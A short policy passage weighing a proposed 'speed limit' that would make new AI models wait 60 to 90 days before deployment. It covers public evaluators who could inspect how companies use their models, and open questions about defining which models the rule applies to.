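The speed limit is a good rule if AI is accelerating its own development as much as METR's finding suggests, because the more a new model adds, the more the rule holds a company back. A public body would have to assign evaluators who can see how a company uses its models, and the rule would have to define precisely which models must wait. Nobody yet knows whether 60 to 90 days is long enough to find out what is wrong with a new model.
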